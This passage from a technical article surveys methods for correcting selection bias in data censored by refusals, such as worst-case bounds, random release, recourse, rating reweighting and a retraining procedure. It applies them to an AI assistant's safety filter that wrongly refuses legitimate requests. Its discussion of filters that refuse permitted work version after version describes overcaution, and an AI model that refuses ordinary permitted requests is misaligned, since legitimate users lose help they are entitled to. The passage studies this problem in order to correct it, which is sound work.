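Chang and Wiens studied hospital data in which doctors test only some patients and the records count everyone else as healthy. A provider makes a similar mistake when it labels every refused prompt as harmful. Their method first trains on tested patients and estimates each patient's chance of having been tested. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Give every untested patient a probability of illness instead of the label "healthy".
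2. Retrain on these probabilities, lowering the predictions for untested patients who closely resemble tested ones.

They measured success with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one set of simulations where doctors tested a quarter of patients, the new method had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients had a slightly higher median, 0.815, but its lowest AUC was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method.

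Chang and Wiens also used the records of 5,301 real patients, about 90% of whom had been tested for sepsis, and hid some of the results. Their method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 reached by a model trained on all the results. The best alternative reached 0.593.

Two fraud detection papers also report gains. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), rules built with guessed labels for blocked payments raised recall by 12.3 percentage points, about four fifths of the 15.0-point gain with true labels. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used newer fraud models' scores as evidence about payments that an older system had blocked. This raised precision, weighted by payment size, by an average of 3.4 points over a similar system trained only on approved payments. According to the paper, the guess may carry over the old system's bias if that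 system blocked a payment because of information the newer models don't have.

These successes relied on information that the German bank lacked. The fraud system could use newer models, and the hospital method could learn from tested patients who resembled the untested ones. Chang and Wiens say that their method can't learn about patients who had no chance of being tested. In the fixed-threshold simulation of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, their method also ended up further than the worst-case method from the model that full data would have produced.

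### Training for the worst case

With that worst-case method, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of a good outcome for each refused case, instead of guessing a single outcome. The lender then trains the model to keep its error small even if the true chance is the least favourable value within those limits.

The limits come from similar requests that the system served. Suppose the chance that a request is harmless can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between two requests. If a refused request lies two units from a group of served requests that were harmless 90% of the time, its chance of being harmless is at least 60%. If it also lies one unit from a served group that was harmless half the time, its chance is at most 65%. Training then moves the model's prediction for the refused request into the range of 60% to 65%.

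The method helps even with no limits, as the earlier example of plain and technical requests shows. Training on full data would have set that filter's parameter θ to 0, while training only on served requests set it to 5. Worst-case training with limits of 0% and 100% gives about 0.11. The filter then rates technical requests 47% likely to be harmless instead of 0.7%. It still refuses them because the threshold is 50%, but they are now close enough to it for a small exploration test or a review of borderline cases to reach them.

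In the lending simulation, the average gap between the upper and lower limits for rejected applicants shrank to eight percentage points as the lender learned from those it accepted. The worst-case model came closer than any rival to the model trained on every outcome. Its performance hardly changed when the assumed rate of change, the 15 points in the example above, was 50% too high or too low. But if the assumed rate is too low, the true chance may fall outside the limits, and the mathematical guarantee may no longer hold.

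A fixed threshold prevents the lender from measuring that rate, because the lender sees no outcomes for the applicants it rejects. The lender can estimate the rate by accepting a few applicants at random, whatever their scores. For text, the provider must also decide how to measure the distance between prompts, and two prompts that differ by one word can differ greatly in danger.

### Exploration and recourse

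Random release can correct a model even if nobody knows in advance which group it has shut out. Another option is *recourse*, which tells rejected people what they could change to get a different decision. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) compared the two using a simulated lender that began with no examples of good borrowers from one group and so rejected nearly everyone in that group. The lender retrained repeatedly on the loans it approved. With random release, it also approved 1% of the applicants it would have rejected, favouring those with the lowest scores in one version. With recourse, every rejected applicant followed the advice and reapplied.

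The table gives results from *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* for a setting where following the advice made applicants more likely to repay.

| Strategy | Approved in the shut-out group | AUC on the lender's own records | AUC on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining alone | 0% | 0.795 | 0.671 |
| Exploration favouring low scores | 21.3% | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 0.767 | 0.727 |
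| Recourse and uniform exploration | 53.0% | 0.767 | 0.738 |
| No missing examples at the start | 58.6% | 0.779 | 0.777 |

Retraining alone scored best on the lender's own records but worst on the whole population. A lender that chose its strategy by the score on its own records would have continued to exclude the group.

Recourse got more of the group approved than exploration alone but ranked the whole population slightly less well. It also fails when people can't make the recommended change, such as when a free-plan user is told to join a verification programme that excludes free plans.

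When a request triggers a safety filter, any advice to the user should make the request less dangerous as well as more likely to pass. Asking a user to drop the operational details from a question about a toxin can make the request safer, but telling them which words triggered the filter helps attackers disguise the same request.

Exploration is slow to gather data on small groups. If toxicologists send 1% of refused requests and the service releases 1% of refusals, it will answer one toxicologist's request for every 10,000 refusals, on average. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests limiting both how often a lender explores and how far below its usual standard it goes. A filter would then release only a few requests just over the threshold. This is safer, but the provider learns nothing about requests that the filter scores as far more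 dangerous, including any it has scored far too high.

### Reweighting ratings by topic

Ratings need a different correction because users, not the service, decide which answers to rate. Suppose biology makes up 10% of conversations but 40% of ratings, and 40% of the biology ratings are positive, compared with 85% of the rest. Overall, 67% of ratings are positive. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations instead gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 85% = 80.5%.

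This corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for unhappy users rating more often within a topic. As before, the ratings alone can't show how much more often they do.

In May 2026, Morandi and Viswanathan tested ways to correct for this on UltraFeedback, a public set of model replies that GPT-4 had scored. They counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory and sorted the prompts into 18 topics, leaving out about half the replies, which didn't fit any topic. They then simulated ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The true share of satisfactory replies was 62.5%.

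| Method | Estimated share satisfactory |
|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 26.2% |
| Weighting by topic | 37.9% |
| Topic model with assumed response rates | 54.8% |

The third method assumed that about 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, but allowed both figures to vary by topic. Its 95% range was wide, from 37.6% to 72.0%, but included the true value in all 50 repeats of the simulation. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the method with the same assumptions missed by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw ratings.

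Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can get both assumptions from its feedback records. That is doubtful for the second, because the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up also depends on how good the answers are. A provider could get more reliable numbers by asking a random sample of users to rate an answer and following up with those who don't reply. Even then, the topic weights would reflect only the conversations that still take place, so a topic that discouraged users have abandoned would get too little weight.

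### Choosing which refused prompts to review

A provider usually still has the refused prompts, so people can label them without answering them. When there are too many to read, it helps to choose those whose labels would be most informative. For a model's worst errors, *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) derives a rule that gives priority to cases whose hidden outcome is very uncertain and would greatly change the size of the error.

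Suppose the odds of harm among refused requests could be anywhere from half to twice those among similar served requests. If half of the served requests were harmful, between 33% and 67% of the refused ones would be. If 2% were harmful, the range would be 1% to 4%. Labeling a refused request in the first case therefore removes over ten times as much uncertainty as in the second, provided a mistake would be equally costly in both. In an experiment on loans with known outcomes, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels, chosen by how much uncertainty they would remove, eliminated a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% for a random choice.

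Estimating totals still takes a random sample, because labels chosen this way don't represent all refusals.

### A retraining procedure for an assistant

Kozodoi and colleagues found that correcting the evaluation helped more than correcting the training data. Their evaluation method repeatedly draws plausible outcomes for rejected applicants, calculates the model's evaluation score each time and averages the results. Using it to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8% in their tests. An AI provider should therefore build its test set before it changes the training data. The steps below apply these findings to an assistant, though nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on one.

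1. Keep refused prompts for as long as the privacy rules allow, with the gate's version, the risk score and the chance that the service would have answered.
2. Draw a test set from incoming requests before any gate acts, and never train on it. If a service refuses 10,000 of a million requests, a random 2,000 will include only about 20 refusals. It can instead draw 1,000 served and 1,000 refused requests, and count each served one 990 times and each refused one ten times.
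3. Have reviewers label the prompts against the current policy, without showing them what the old gate decided.
4. Write or check a good reply for each refused training prompt that the policy allows. The label shows that the assistant should answer, but the log contains no answer to learn from. For prompts that the policy forbids, the training example should be a good refusal.
5. Train with the correction that the data support: inverse weights where the release rate is known, and worst-case limits where the service answered nothing. Guessed outcomes need a check against a random sample.
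6. Compare the new assistant with the old one on the test set, counting wrongful refusals and harmful answers separately. For the most dangerous prompts, check only whether the gate blocks them, so that the test doesn't produce the harmful text.

The provider should repeat the comparison after every round of retraining, since several of the failures above took many rounds to appear.

| Warning sign | Likely problem |
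|---|---|
| Scores rise on served requests but not on the test set drawn before the gate | The model has improved only on what the old gate let through |
| Accuracy rises while recall on harmful requests falls | Harmful examples have become rare in the data |
| One kind of request is refused every time, version after version | No outcome can ever correct the gate |
| The effective sample size is a small fraction of the log | A handful of released requests decides the result |
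| The estimate moves a lot when the assumption about refused requests changes | The assumption is producing the answer |
| Ratings improve while users in a heavily refused field disappear | Dissatisfied users have left |

Higher satisfaction never by itself justifies answering a harmful request. Suppose reviewers find that 750 of the 1,000 refused test prompts were legitimate and 250 were attempts at misuse. A new assistant answers 600 of the legitimate prompts and 50 of the misuse attempts, and all 650 users would be pleased. At the same rates, it would serve 6,000 legitimate users and give 500 harmful answers across the 10,000 refusals. All 6,500 answers would count as successes in a satisfaction score. The provider should therefore use satisfaction only to choose among replies that the policy allows, and should set its limit on harmful answers before it sees the results.
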